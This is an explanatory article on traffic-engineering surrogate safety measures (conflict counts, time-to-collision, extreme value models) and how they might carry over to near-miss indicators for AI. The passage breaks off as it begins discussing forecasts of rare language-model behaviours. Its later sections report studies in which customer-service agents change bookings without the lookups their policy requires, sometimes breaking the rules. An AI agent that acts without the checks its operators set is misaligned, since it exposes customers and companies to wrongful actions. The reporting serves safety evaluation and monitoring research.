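# Surrogate safety measures from traffic engineering and near-miss indicators for AI

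## What do traffic engineers measure when crashes are too rare to count?

Surrogate safety measures are quantities that engineers can observe without a crash and use instead of crash counts to judge how safe a road is. The best known is the traffic conflict, an observable situation in which road users would be at risk of colliding if they kept moving as they were. The field dates from the late 1960s, when researchers at General Motors began to count such events at American intersections. Researchers mainly hope that counting near-collisions for a few days can replace counting collisions for several years. People who work on AI safety have proposed counting near misses for a similar reason, but their task is harder because the event they fear most has never happened.

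### The trouble with counting crashes

The engineer Ezra Hauer defined the safety of a junction as the number of crashes of a given type expected there over a given time. Engineers can't observe this number directly, so they estimate it from police records, which show only one outcome of a random process. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong note in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that even busy urban junctions may need several years of observation before the estimate is usable.

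*The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) reports crash records for three fairly busy intersections in a Swedish city. Each had between 4 and 10 crashes a year, of which only one or two injured anybody. If injury crashes arrive at random and average one a year, the chance of a year with none is about 37 percent. A junction twice as dangerous would still have no injury crashes in about one year in seven. Even ten years of records would leave the estimated crash rate uncertain by roughly a third either way, and the traffic will have changed in that time. *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective* (Svensson, 1998) cites Finnish and American figures according to which an average driver has a near-accident once a month, an accident once in 7.5 years, an injury accident once in 100 years and a fatal one once in 2,000 years.

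Crash data have other problems. Laureshyn and Várhelyi (2018) point out in *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* that many crashes go unreported, especially those involving pedestrians and cyclists, and that crash records seldom show what the road users were doing beforehand. They also see an ethical problem in waiting for enough people to get hurt before assessing a site's safety. Laureshyn and Saunier (2025) observe in *Surrogate measures of safety* that low- and middle-income countries may have no usable crash data.

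A crash count is a lagging indicator because it measures harm that has already occurred. A leading indicator changes before the harm does, and engineers would like to use conflict counts as one. Svensson describes a case where conflict counts helped engineers evaluate a change quickly. Pedestrians on a multi-lane road were in danger when one car stopped for them and another overtook it in the next lane. Engineers marked out a buffer zone in front of the crossing, hoping that drivers would stop further back. The number of serious conflicts stayed the same, as did speeds and drivers' willingness to stop, so the engineers could look for a better solution without waiting years for crash data. This approach assumes that conflicts track crashes, which is a separate and harder question.

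### From brake lights to seconds

Aviation researchers were already collecting "pilot errors" and "critical incidents" in the 1940s and 1950s. In road traffic, the usual starting point is *Traffic conflict characteristics* (Perkins and Harris, 1968). Perkins and Harris worked for General Motors, which wanted to know whether its cars behaved differently from other makes at intersections. They counted as conflicts both evasive actions, which an observer could recognise by a brake light or a sudden lane change, and traffic violations, even when no other vehicle was near. *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975) describes how observers collected the data. Two people sat in a parked car 100 to 300 feet from the junction, one counting conflicts against a list of more than twenty criteria and the other counting vehicles. They counted for 15 minutes on one approach,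 then took 15 minutes to write up the data and move to the opposite approach. Alternating this way for a ten-hour day gave them two and a half hours of data for each approach.

The method was cheap and easy to teach, but drivers also brake for comfort or out of caution, so observers cannot tell a serious event from a trivial one by brake lights alone. In Britain, Spicer introduced five grades of severity in 1971, from precautionary braking to a collision, but the grade depended on the observer's judgement.

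Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed a physical unit instead: the time left until the two vehicles collide. Time-to-collision (TTC) assumes that both road users keep their present speed and course. For one car catching up with another it is a simple division:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

Time to collision (TTC) is harder to calculate when vehicles' paths cross. In *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Traffic Conflicts Techniques*, edited by Kraay (1982), Van der Horst extended each vehicle's path as a straight line and calculated when each vehicle would enter and leave the area where the paths cross. If the two periods overlap, the vehicles are on a collision course, and TTC is the time until the later vehicle reaches that area. Otherwise, TTC is infinite.

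Hayward plotted time to collision (TTC) throughout an encounter between two vehicles. TTC falls by one second every second while both vehicles hold their speed and course. When a driver brakes or swerves, TTC falls more slowly, reaches a minimum, and then rises, becoming infinite once the vehicles are no longer on a collision course. He used the minimum to measure how close the encounter had come to a crash, and suggested calling an encounter a serious conflict if its minimum TTC was below 1.0 second.

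In Sweden, Christer Hydén instead used the TTC at the moment when one of the road users begins evasive action, a value known as Time-to-Accident. *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation* (Hydén, 1987) sets out the Swedish technique in full. The early threshold for a serious conflict was 1.5 seconds, and it is still used. Experiments in the Canadian paper *Traffic Conflicts for Road User Safety Studies* also found 1.5 seconds a reasonable index of hazard. The threshold is nonetheless a convention, because nothing physical changes at that value.

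The choice between the two readings affects how severe an encounter appears. Suppose a car is 15 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s when its driver brakes, 1.5 seconds before they would collide. The minimum TTC is about 1.4 seconds if he brakes at 5 m/s² and about 1.1 seconds if he brakes at 4 m/s². The Swedish measure gives both encounters the same severity because the danger was the same when the driver reacted. Hayward's minimum also depends on how well he responded.

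Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022) argue for the Swedish reading in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*. An analyst knows the minimum TTC only after the crash has been avoided, so a conflict defined by that minimum is an alternative to a crash and cannot be a step towards one. They add that any TTC calculated after braking has begun rests on a poor forecast, since the driver is no longer carrying on as before. Yet most studies that work from video or simulation use the minimum, because a computer can easily pick the lowest number in a series, while finding the start of an evasive action requires some understanding of what the driver was doing.

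Neither reading works for a near miss without a collision course. Suppose a car turns across a cycle track and clears it, and 0.8 seconds later a cyclist rides through the same spot. TTC may have been infinite throughout, though few cyclists would call the event safe. For such cases engineers use post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving at it. They can calculate it from two recorded times, without predicting how either road user will move. The Dutch technique accepts either TTC or PET and treats a PET below 1 second as critical in built-up areas, on the reasoning that a slight disturbance would have put the two on a collision course. Svensson leaves such events out of her scale, because without a collision course there can be no collision. In practice the distinction is not always clear. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that when software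 is used to re-measure conflicts that trained Swedish observers scored as serious, it often detects a tiny time gap instead of a strict collision course.

### Why speed came into the scale

The severity of a conflict depends on more than TTC. The car above, closing a 15 m gap at 10 m/s, has a TTC of 1.5 seconds, and so does a car closing a 30 m gap at 20 m/s. If the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed, each driver must bring the closing speed to zero before the gap runs out. The constant deceleration this requires is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap.

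| Gap | Closing speed | TTC | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² |

The first driver needs to brake firmly, while the second needs to decelerate at about two-thirds of g, the acceleration of gravity. Davis and colleagues cite simulator and test-track research that puts the rough border between near-crashes and crashes at 0.65 g. A rule based only on TTC gives the two events the same score.

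Swedish researchers ran into this problem when they extended their 1.5-second rule from city streets to rural intersections, where vehicles move faster. Svensson and Hydén (2006), in *Estimating the severity of safety related behaviour*, graded events by both time and speed. As Davis and colleagues formulate it, severity depends on TTC divided by closing speed, and a lower value means a worse conflict. The deceleration needed to avoid a collision is half the inverse of that ratio, so the scale in effect ranks events by how hard somebody must brake. American studies of instrumented cars similarly defined a near-crash as an event that needed a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the vehicle's limits.

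In practice, the Swedish technique uses a diagram that plots Time-to-Accident against the speed of the road user who acts first. Its severity lines are based on a car's ability to stop on dry asphalt. The diagram also captures some of the likely consequences, because higher speed means worse injuries if the evasive action fails. It suits cars better than cyclists and pedestrians, since cyclists tend to swerve and pedestrians can stop almost at once. When either of them reacts first, their low speed also lowers the severity score. In an example from Laureshyn and Várhelyi, a cyclist and a right-turning car had 0.8 seconds left, at a speed of 11 km/h, and the conflict still fell short of "serious". Svensson's remedy was to lower the threshold for "serious" by a level or two. Shbeeb proposed always using the motor vehicle's speed in conflicts with pedestrians.

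### Running a conflict study

The classic study needs an observer with a watch, a pencil and forms. Swedish observers train for a week, partly on recorded conflicts, and then work in spells of one to two hours. For each conflict, the observer notes who reacted first, estimates that person's speed and distance from the collision point, and draws a sketch. A table converts the two estimates into the time needed to reach that point, so 20 m at 50 km/h gives 1.4 seconds. One observer can manage a simple four-way junction. The manual advises against wearing a reflective vest, which road users would notice, and against sitting in a car, where the observer misses too much. In a before-and-after study, the same person should make both sets of observations, and the second may have to wait up to six months while road users get used to the change.

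In *Methods for Assessing Traffic Safety in Developing Countries*, Almqvist and Hydén trained eight people in Cochabamba, Bolivia, four of them traffic police, to score traffic conflicts. The training took a week, and they judged the trainees' scoring adequate. Svensson reports that in the Malmö trials, Swedish observers' time estimates were off by only 0.05 seconds on average and their speed estimates were about 3 km/h too low, but they missed about 26 percent of the conflicts they should have scored. A steady miss rate has little effect on a comparison of one junction before and after a change, but more on an estimate of the absolute number of conflicts.

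Video lets analysts review what happened, and Van der Horst's system of the early 1980s already had the essentials. An operator marked each vehicle's position on every twelfth frame, 0.24 seconds apart, and a computer converted screen positions into street positions using at least four reference points measured on the road. These positions were used to calculate speeds and TTC curves. He studied junctions where cars cross cycle tracks in The Hague and Tilburg, and divided the number of conflicts by the product of the two traffic flows. Some correction for exposure, the amount of activity in which a conflict could have happened, is necessary because a busy junction will produce more conflicts than a quiet one whatever its design. A junction with its speed hump right at the cycle track had more conflicts relative to traffic than one with the hump 5 m before it, whether the TTC cut-off was 1.0,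 1.25 or 1.5 seconds.

Newer software also tries to detect the evasive action. Johnsson and Laureshyn compare each road user's path with the paths of those who passed unhindered, and take the evasive action to start when the path no longer resembles any unhindered one. The method works for a first encounter but fails when a road user is already reacting to someone else, which is when conflicts are more common.

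Engineers turned to counting conflicts because crashes were too rare, but conflicts have become rarer too. Around 2000, thirty hours of observation at a site gave enough serious conflicts for an analysis. By 2017, researchers were finding 75 to 80 hours barely enough, and Laureshyn and Várhelyi now recommend at least a week in a European city. They attribute this to safer roads.

### The severity pyramid

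All these techniques rely on a picture of how events of different severity relate. Heinrich, writing about industrial accidents, described a pyramid with a few fatal accidents at the top, more injuries below, then minor accidents and close calls. He conjectured that the ratios between the levels were stable. Hydén's traffic version has undisturbed passages at the base, followed by potential conflicts, slight conflicts in which the evasive action is under control, serious conflicts in which it starts late, and finally accidents. If the ratios hold, an engineer can count the less severe events and calculate the number of accidents.

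The pyramid shape is a hypothesis, and the measured shapes are less regular. Svensson cites Swedish figures of about one police-reported injury accident per 8,000 serious conflicts where cars cross at right angles, and one per 36,000 where their paths are closer to parallel. A single pyramid for a whole junction therefore combines several different ones. The wide base is also doubtful if every event in the pyramid must involve an evasive action, because road users who are very far apart have no reason to take one. When Svensson recorded encounters between vehicles and pedestrians at three intersections, there were fewer at either end of the severity scale than in between.

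For vehicles driving straight ahead, the bulge was narrow and at fairly high severity at the junction without traffic lights, while at the signalised junctions it spread over many milder levels. Svensson thinks that frequent, moderately tense encounters may keep road users alert and so prevent the most severe ones, whereas a junction where nearly everything goes smoothly can produce an occasional event with high potential for injury. Three junctions are weak evidence for this. But if she is right, moderate conflicts could rise while serious ones fall, and an engineer who counted only the moderate ones would wrongly conclude that safety had worsened.

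## How well do near-crashes predict crashes?

In 1982 Hauer wrote the relation between conflicts and crashes as a single equation, which Davis and colleagues later generalised:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

The crash-to-conflict ratio is the probability that a conflict of a given kind ends in a crash. Early Swedish work with the 1.5-second rule put it on the order of 10⁻⁵, or one crash per 100,000 serious conflicts. At that ratio, a junction with 100 serious conflicts a day, or 36,500 a year, would have about 0.37 crashes a year.

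A week of observation at this junction yields about 700 conflicts, and if they arrive at random, the count is uncertain by only about 4 percent. The ratio of crashes to conflicts is much less certain. "On the order of 10⁻⁵" could mean anything from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, which at this junction ranges from one crash in nine years to one crash a year. Engineers can measure the ratio directly only by counting crashes, which is what they hoped to avoid. They would need about 25 crashes to know it to within 20 percent, which would take almost 70 years at this junction. So they pool crashes from many junctions and assume that the ratio is the same at all of them.

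*Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Hauer and Garder, 1986) gives a statistical way to test such assumptions. Conflict counts help predict crashes only if engineers can estimate the ratio of crashes to conflicts precisely and that ratio is stable from one place or period to another. The ratio varies with the type of conflict, by more than fourfold between right-angle and near-parallel conflicts in the Swedish injury figures.

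### Estimating crashes without crash records

Some researchers try to do without a measured ratio. They treat nearness to a crash as a continuous scale with crashes at the far end, and study how quickly events become rarer towards that end. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample, which hydrologists also use to estimate floods higher than any on record.

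Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, set out the two standard versions. Both start by reversing the sign of TTC, so that the most dangerous events have the largest values and a crash corresponds to zero. In the block maxima version, analysts divide the data into blocks, such as hours or single encounters, and keep only the worst value in each. For a wide range of underlying distributions, the maxima of large blocks approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

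G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

μ sets the location of the curve, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail. Once analysts fit these three numbers, 1 − G(0) is the probability of a crash in a block. In the peaks-over-threshold version, they keep every value beyond a chosen threshold and fit a related curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to how far each value exceeds the threshold. A low threshold lets ordinary driving distort the fit, while a high one leaves too few events.

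The result depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper end point, and if that point is below zero, crashes are impossible under the fitted model. When Campbell and co-workers first tried the approach in 1996, on data from instrumented cars, they got a crash probability of zero for all three measures.

Tarko (2018), in *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts*, gave the extrapolation a causal basis. In his model a conflict begins with a failure: a driver does not notice a hazard, and TTC drops below a threshold x_c that drivers would normally keep. The cars collide if the driver's delay in reacting reaches x_c. Tarko argued that delays of this kind follow a Lomax distribution, in which the probability of a delay longer than x is (1 + θx)^(−k). The crash-to-conflict ratio is then

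P(crash | conflict) = (1 + θx_c)^(−k)

The data are seldom good enough to estimate both θ and k, so Tarko sets θ at 1/x_c, which reduces the formula to 2^(−k). Analysts then estimate k from the observed delays. *Estimating the Conflict-crash Relationship* (Tarko, 2022) applies this method to rear-end conflicts from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a large American study of instrumented cars.

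| Drivers | Threshold | Conflicts | k | Crash probability per conflict | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 45–64 | 1.45 s | 47 | 11.257 | 0.0004 | 0.019 |
| Men 45–64 | 1.45 s | 56 | 9.885 | 0.0011 | 0.059 |
| Men 16–24 | 1.25 s | 52 | 7.040 | 0.0076 | 0.395 |

The older women and the young men had about the same number of conflicts, but the young men's were almost 19 times as likely to end in a crash, a difference that counting conflicts alone would not have shown.

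However, the method extrapolates far beyond the typical delay. With k at 11.257, half of the women's delays would be shorter than 0.1 seconds, but the crash probability depends on delays of 1.45 seconds. In Tarko's simulations with samples of 100 conflicts, the estimate varied by chance from 0.16 to 1.02 expected crashes, a range wider than the gap between the safest and riskiest groups of drivers.

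### Crashes of another kind

These methods assume that crashes and the events observed come from the same distribution. Campbell's group already saw the difficulty, and Davis and colleagues put it formally. If driving is a mixture of normal driving and close calls, then

P(crash) = P(crash | normal) × P(normal) + P(crash | close call) × P(close call)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 in 1,000 encounters are normal and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, while the remaining one is dangerous and has a one-in-10,000 chance. About 99 percent of crashes then come from 0.1 percent of encounters. A sample of 300 encounters will probably contain no dangerous ones, and analysts will then estimate the wrong risk however well they fit a curve to the sample. A larger sample may not solve the problem, because the usual theorems about extreme values need not hold when different kinds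 of encounters are mixed. One remedy is to find something observable that distinguishes the kinds, such as traffic flow, and let the fitted curve vary with it.

Davis and colleagues also derived a formula for the crash-to-conflict ratio in situations that require the same minimum evasive action to prevent a crash. The ratio is the probability that drivers do less than this minimum, divided by the probability that they do just enough. They applied the formula to five pairs of cars on a Minnesota freeway, where each following driver had stopped in time while braking at most about 11 percent harder than necessary. Using test data on how hard surprised drivers brake, they calculated the probability that each encounter could have been a crash. The five probabilities add up to 0.142 expected crashes, of which 0.138 comes from one pair, whose follower needed to brake at 5.2 m/s². Another follower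 had a similarly small margin but needed to brake at only 1.9 m/s², which almost any driver manages, so the probability of a crash was practically zero.

Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, analysed the 100-Car Study, which recorded about 100 instrumented cars for roughly a year. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Much of this difference follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires an evasive manoeuvre. As a result, the near-crashes include no counterpart to the most common kind of crash in this group, in which the driver never reacts.

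Despite this, Guo's team did not reject near-crashes. In their view, the driver's reaction separates a near-crash from a crash, so they looked instead at contributing factors such as drowsiness or ice. None of these factors appeared only in crashes. The team then estimated how much each factor raised the risk, first from crashes alone and then from crashes and near-crashes together. The pooled estimates were more precise but always lower. Near-crashes outnumbered crashes by about eleven to one, so they dominated the pooled result. The team recommends treating a pooled estimate as a lower bound, which is reasonable for the factors they tested, but the bias may not run in the same direction elsewhere.

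In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) tested the same data more strictly and found a "severe discrepancy" between near-crashes and crashes in which the instrumented car hit the one ahead. Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud give the calculation in *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*. Only 29 of 384 near-crashes had radar signals clean enough to yield a minimum TTC. With the fitted values μ = −1.21, σ = 0.21 and ξ = −0.096, the formula above gives a crash probability of about 0.0002 per event, or 0.09 expected crashes for the 398 near-crashes and crashes together. The published 95 percent interval was 0.07 to 0.09. The study had recorded 14 crashes, more than 150 times as many as expected.

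The explanation was a mixture of the kind Davis describes. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while all the usable near-crashes happened at higher speeds. Jonasson and Rootzén concluded that these crashes have little relevance for improving safety, so the near-crashes may still be informative about more serious collisions. The narrow interval is still a reason for caution, because it covers only the uncertainty of the fit and not the possibility that the near-crashes were the wrong kind.

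### Ranking places and drivers

The evidence is best for ranking sites or drivers by how dangerous they are, but even here the early results were poor. Oppe (1977), in *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique*, reviewed studies that used the broad General Motors definition of a conflict. Baker's data on 392 intersections gave a correlation of 0.458 between conflicts and accidents. A reanalysis of Perkins and Harris's data gave 0.48, so conflicts explained 23 percent of the variation in accidents. Traffic volume may account for part of this relationship, since busy intersections have more conflicts and more accidents. Spicer counted only serious conflicts and got a rank correlation of 0.93, but from six measurements at one intersection.

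Oppe pointed out that if conflicts are to replace accidents as the measure of safety, the correlation between them should be close to one, not just above zero. But accident counts are so noisy that they predict each other poorly. At 240 intersections, the correlation between one year's accidents and another's was between 0.62 and 0.69. Oppe therefore thought the correlation between conflicts and accidents was unlikely to be much higher than 0.65 for a single year of accidents, or 0.85 for three. A perfect measure of the underlying risk could predict accidents somewhat better than another noisy accident count does, but a modest correlation is still weaker evidence against conflicts than it might seem.

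Later studies had mixed results. Davis and colleagues cite work from the 1980s by Cooper and by Migletz in which crashes rose with conflicts in some cases, fell in others, and showed no relation in still others. Sayed and Zein found that conflicts explained 70 to 77 percent of the variation in crashes at signalised junctions. In the 100-Car Study, each additional near-crash in a driver's record was associated with a 23 percent higher crash frequency.

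The largest recent test uses hard braking, a cruder signal than a conflict because it requires no information about other road users. *From Lagging to Leading*, by Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, compared braking events from cars using Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after controlling for road type, ramps and number of lanes. One merge between two California freeways had over 70 times the average freeway rate of hard braking and more than 80 crashes in ten years.

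The relation was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice the braking rate goes with about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. A transport department could use such data to decide which roads to inspect first, but a formula for estimating crashes from braking in one state would be badly wrong in the other. The braking data came from September 2025 and most of the crashes were from earlier years, so the study could detect only risks that persist, such as a bad road layout.

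### Comparing before and after

Someone who compares a junction before and after a change does not need to know the crash-to-conflict ratio, provided it stays the same:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = (conflicts after ÷ conflicts before) × (ratio after ÷ ratio before)

If the ratio of crashes to conflicts stays the same after a change to a site, a 30 percent fall in conflicts means a 30 percent fall in expected crashes. This assumption is in one respect weaker than the one required for ranking sites, because the site and most of its users remain the same. But the change can alter the ratio, for example by removing mild conflicts and leaving dangerous ones.

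Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, show how large the error can be when analysts add up different kinds of near-crash. The SHRP 2 data contained about 16 near-crashes for every severe crash when a car turned across another's path, but 115 for rear-end conflicts. At these ratios, a fleet with 160 turning near-crashes and 1,150 rear-end near-crashes would have about ten severe crashes of each type. If a driver-assistance system prevented half of the rear-end near-crashes and crashes but none of the turning ones, near-crashes would fall by 44 percent but severe crashes by only 25 percent. The paper recommends weighting each type by its own ratio.

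Their correction still assumes that, within each type, the system prevents the same share of near-crashes as of crashes. They warn that this may be false, and that a system could even reduce near-crashes while causing more severe crashes. Such an effect would not show up in any weighting based on past driving.

In *Safety impact of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles*, Sha, Singh and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in a simulation of traffic in Manchester. As automated cars replaced most human drivers, conflicts per kilometre fell by 53 to 58 percent, but crashes estimated with Tarko's model fell by only 34 to 48 percent. They set a lower TTC threshold for automated cars, 0.5 or 1.0 seconds instead of 1.5, so some of the drop in conflicts comes from the narrower definition of a conflict. They had no real crash data to check which figure was more accurate.

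Direct tests of before-and-after comparisons would need sites where researchers counted both conflicts and crashes for long enough before and after a change. Such tests are rare, and *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* lists the general scarcity of validation studies among the field's main gaps.

### Predicting the number of crashes

Predictions of the absolute number of crashes have the weakest record. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) filmed twelve signalised intersections in Indiana for eight hours each and used post-encroachment times to estimate the number of right-angle collisions. At seven of the twelve, the estimate fell within the 95 percent range they calculated from historical crash counts. Exact estimates would have fallen within that range at about eleven. At one site the model's estimate was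 387 collisions, an outlier that Tarko later left off his plot of the results.

Eight hours of observation was too short. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks would match the precision of four years of crash counts, but more data would reduce only the random error. Tarko later reported in *Primer to Traffic Conflicts* (2019) that predicted and recorded crashes at these intersections were correlated, but that the predictions were about 20 times too high. An engineer could still have used them to rank the intersections roughly.

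Other studies have had better results. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) found that estimates from a 250,000 km field test were reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions, the type for which the 100-Car forecast failed. The 100-Car researchers counted any contact as a crash, however slight, which may explain some of the difference. *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems*, a Purdue dissertation that Tarko supervised, carefully selected conflicts by how drivers braked and steered, and its estimate was also close to the number of crashes recorded in SHRP 2.

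Another apparent success is less persuasive. Researchers in Michigan used data from 117 trips along a short stretch of highway to predict 12 road departures a year, and the stretch actually had 1.8 road-departure crashes a year. Many cars that leave the road do not crash, so almost any prediction above 1.8 would have been consistent with the crash record.

The approach is still widely used. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and co-workers, who fit extreme value models to data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate crash risk in real time. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites evidence that extreme value models predict crash frequency more accurately than regressions on conflict counts. That may well be right, but the models could be more accurate than regression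 and still have errors as large as those found in Indiana.

Severity is a further difficulty, because the most severe crashes matter most and are the rarest. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, 2026) rated 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by severity and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It concluded that near-crashes are a useful substitute in modelling events of moderate and high severity, but that the substitute still needs improvement for extreme crashes.

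## Which near-miss indicators have been proposed for AI?

An automated car can get into ordinary traffic conflicts, so engineers can measure its TTC and PET as they would for any other car. Language models, and the agents that developers build from them to carry out tasks with software tools, have no closing speed, so researchers have had to decide afresh what it means for such a system to nearly cause harm. No published work appears to apply TTC or the traffic conflict technique by name to an AI catastrophe. The proposals draw on software testing, extreme value theory, criminology, intelligence analysis and workplace safety, and they are connected to traffic engineering only by analogy. The analogy is useful because a near-miss indicator needs counterparts to the conflict, the crash and the exposure, and some of the proposals lack one.

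### Automated cars

Automated test cars usually have a safety driver, who takes over when the software seems about to make a mistake. This prevents crashes, but nobody learns what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, simulated what could have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, and counted the collisions. These results are uncertain because the other driver might have braked and avoided a simulated collision, or done something unexpected and caused one where the simulation showed none. The paper suggested assigning probabilities to a range of outcomes instead of choosing one.

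Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Fractional Collisions* for Nuro, another developer of automated cars. For each encounter between two road users, they identify which one did something surprising and which had to respond. They find the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the danger and simulate many responses from that moment, using data on how quickly and how hard people brake. A crash model estimates the severity of each simulated collision. In one example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car, with a 20 percent probability of a collision that causes injury, 30 percent of one that only damages property, and 50 percent of no collision, so the encounter counts as half a collision. Adding up these fractions gives the expected number of collisions for the distance driven, much as Davis and colleagues added up five probabilities for their pairs of cars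 in Minnesota. Conflict, crash and exposure (miles driven or simulated) keep their usual meanings.

The team tested the method on reconstructed scenes from SHRP 2 and from dashboard cameras supplied by a company called Nexar.

| Data | Real collisions | Near-collisions | Fractional collisions | Collisions if nobody reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 | 17 | 65 | 17.15 | 34 |
| Nexar | 131 | 37 | 78.7 | 141 |

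The SHRP 2 estimate is within 1 percent of the real number of collisions, while the Nexar estimate is 40 percent too low. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the mix of scenes in the Nexar data. A real collision usually scores less than one, so the total will be too low if the set has too few near-collisions to compensate. The SHRP 2 result also depends on the mix. The team selected its scenes from a pool that began with 33 collisions and 497 near-collisions. The chosen collisions scored 0.74 on average and the near-collisions 0.07. If the omitted scenes were like the chosen ones, the scores for the whole pool would have added up to about 59 collisions, compared with 33 real ones.

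The method can still find faults in software before anyone crashes. In a quarter of a million simulated miles, Nuro's software started six conflicts that together amounted to an estimated 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 collisions with property damage. These totals are probably too high because the simulation replays recorded traffic, and recorded drivers can't react when the simulated car leaves the original car's path. The team accepts this because it would rather investigate a harmless event than miss a dangerous one.

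A measure tuned to human drivers may not work for software. A TTC of 1.5 seconds marks a serious conflict because people need much of that time to react, and a computer may need less. Software may also fail for different reasons, such as not detecting an object at all, and a long TTC doesn't protect against that. A crash-to-conflict ratio estimated from human drivers would then be too high or too low for software. Roy-Singh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the human model only for humans. When the automated car has to respond, they run its actual software and compare the result with what people would have done. In 205 reconstructed scenes, the software had 26 collisions, against 68 expected for the modelled humans. The comparison depends on the simulator's accuracy and, when the software starts the conflict, on the assumption that people respond to an automated car as they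 would to each other.

### Agents that skip a required check

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM (2026) study agents that handle customer requests under company rules. Tests of such agents usually compare the final state of a database with the correct one. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says he booked this morning. If the agent cancels without looking up the booking date, the final state is still correct as long as the customer told the truth. The researchers call this a near miss or latent failure.

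The detector builds on ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into short programs that each check whether the policy allows a particular action. For every action that changed the database, the detector runs the corresponding program and records what information the program has to look up. It then searches the agent's record before that action for the same lookup or an equivalent one, since an agent can often find a booking date in several ways. If the agent made no such lookup but the final state is still correct, the case is a near miss.

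Six agents each attempted 50 airline tasks four times, which makes 200 runs per agent.

| Agent | Runs with a policy violation | Runs that changed data | Near misses, as a share of runs that changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 12.0% | 98 | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 116 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 85 | 14.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 18.2% | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 20.7% | 144 | 8.4% |
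| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.5% | 97 | 14.4% |

The most common omission was not checking that a new flight was available before switching to it. In traffic terms, the conflict is a change made without the necessary lookup, the crash is a policy violation, and the exposure is the number of runs that change data. Dividing by all 200 runs instead would halve most of the rates.

Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between near misses and violations. GPT5-chat had the fewest violations and the most near misses, and the correlation across the six agents is about −0.6. Six agents are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but the result doesn't support ranking agents by their near misses.

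One reason may be that the crash-to-conflict ratio depends on the customers as well as the agent. If one customer in a thousand lies about the booking date, a thousand skipped checks will lead to about one wrongful cancellation. But if fraudsters learn that the agent doesn't check, nearly every skipped check could lead to one, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Traffic engineers seldom face this problem, since few road users seek out inattentive drivers.

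The measured rate also depends on the detector. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs from two agents by hand and found near misses in 7 percent of each agent's runs. The results from detection code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex gave rates of 17 and 20 percent because it often missed lookups that the agent had made. The team used Claude Sonnet 4's code for all six agents but had checked it against human labels for only two.

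*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses the same idea to compare two ways of keeping agents within a policy. On 40 retail tasks, the two systems were almost equally successful, with 120 and 117 correct runs, but PolicyGuide skipped a required lookup in 34.7 percent of its data changes, compared with 47.3 percent for the older PolicyGuard. On telephone-support tasks the near-miss rate was zero, but this shows little about safety because the detector could not represent evidence that came up in conversation, such as a customer's confirmation of a price.

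### Rare answers from language models

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the small test how bad the worst queries will be after release. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

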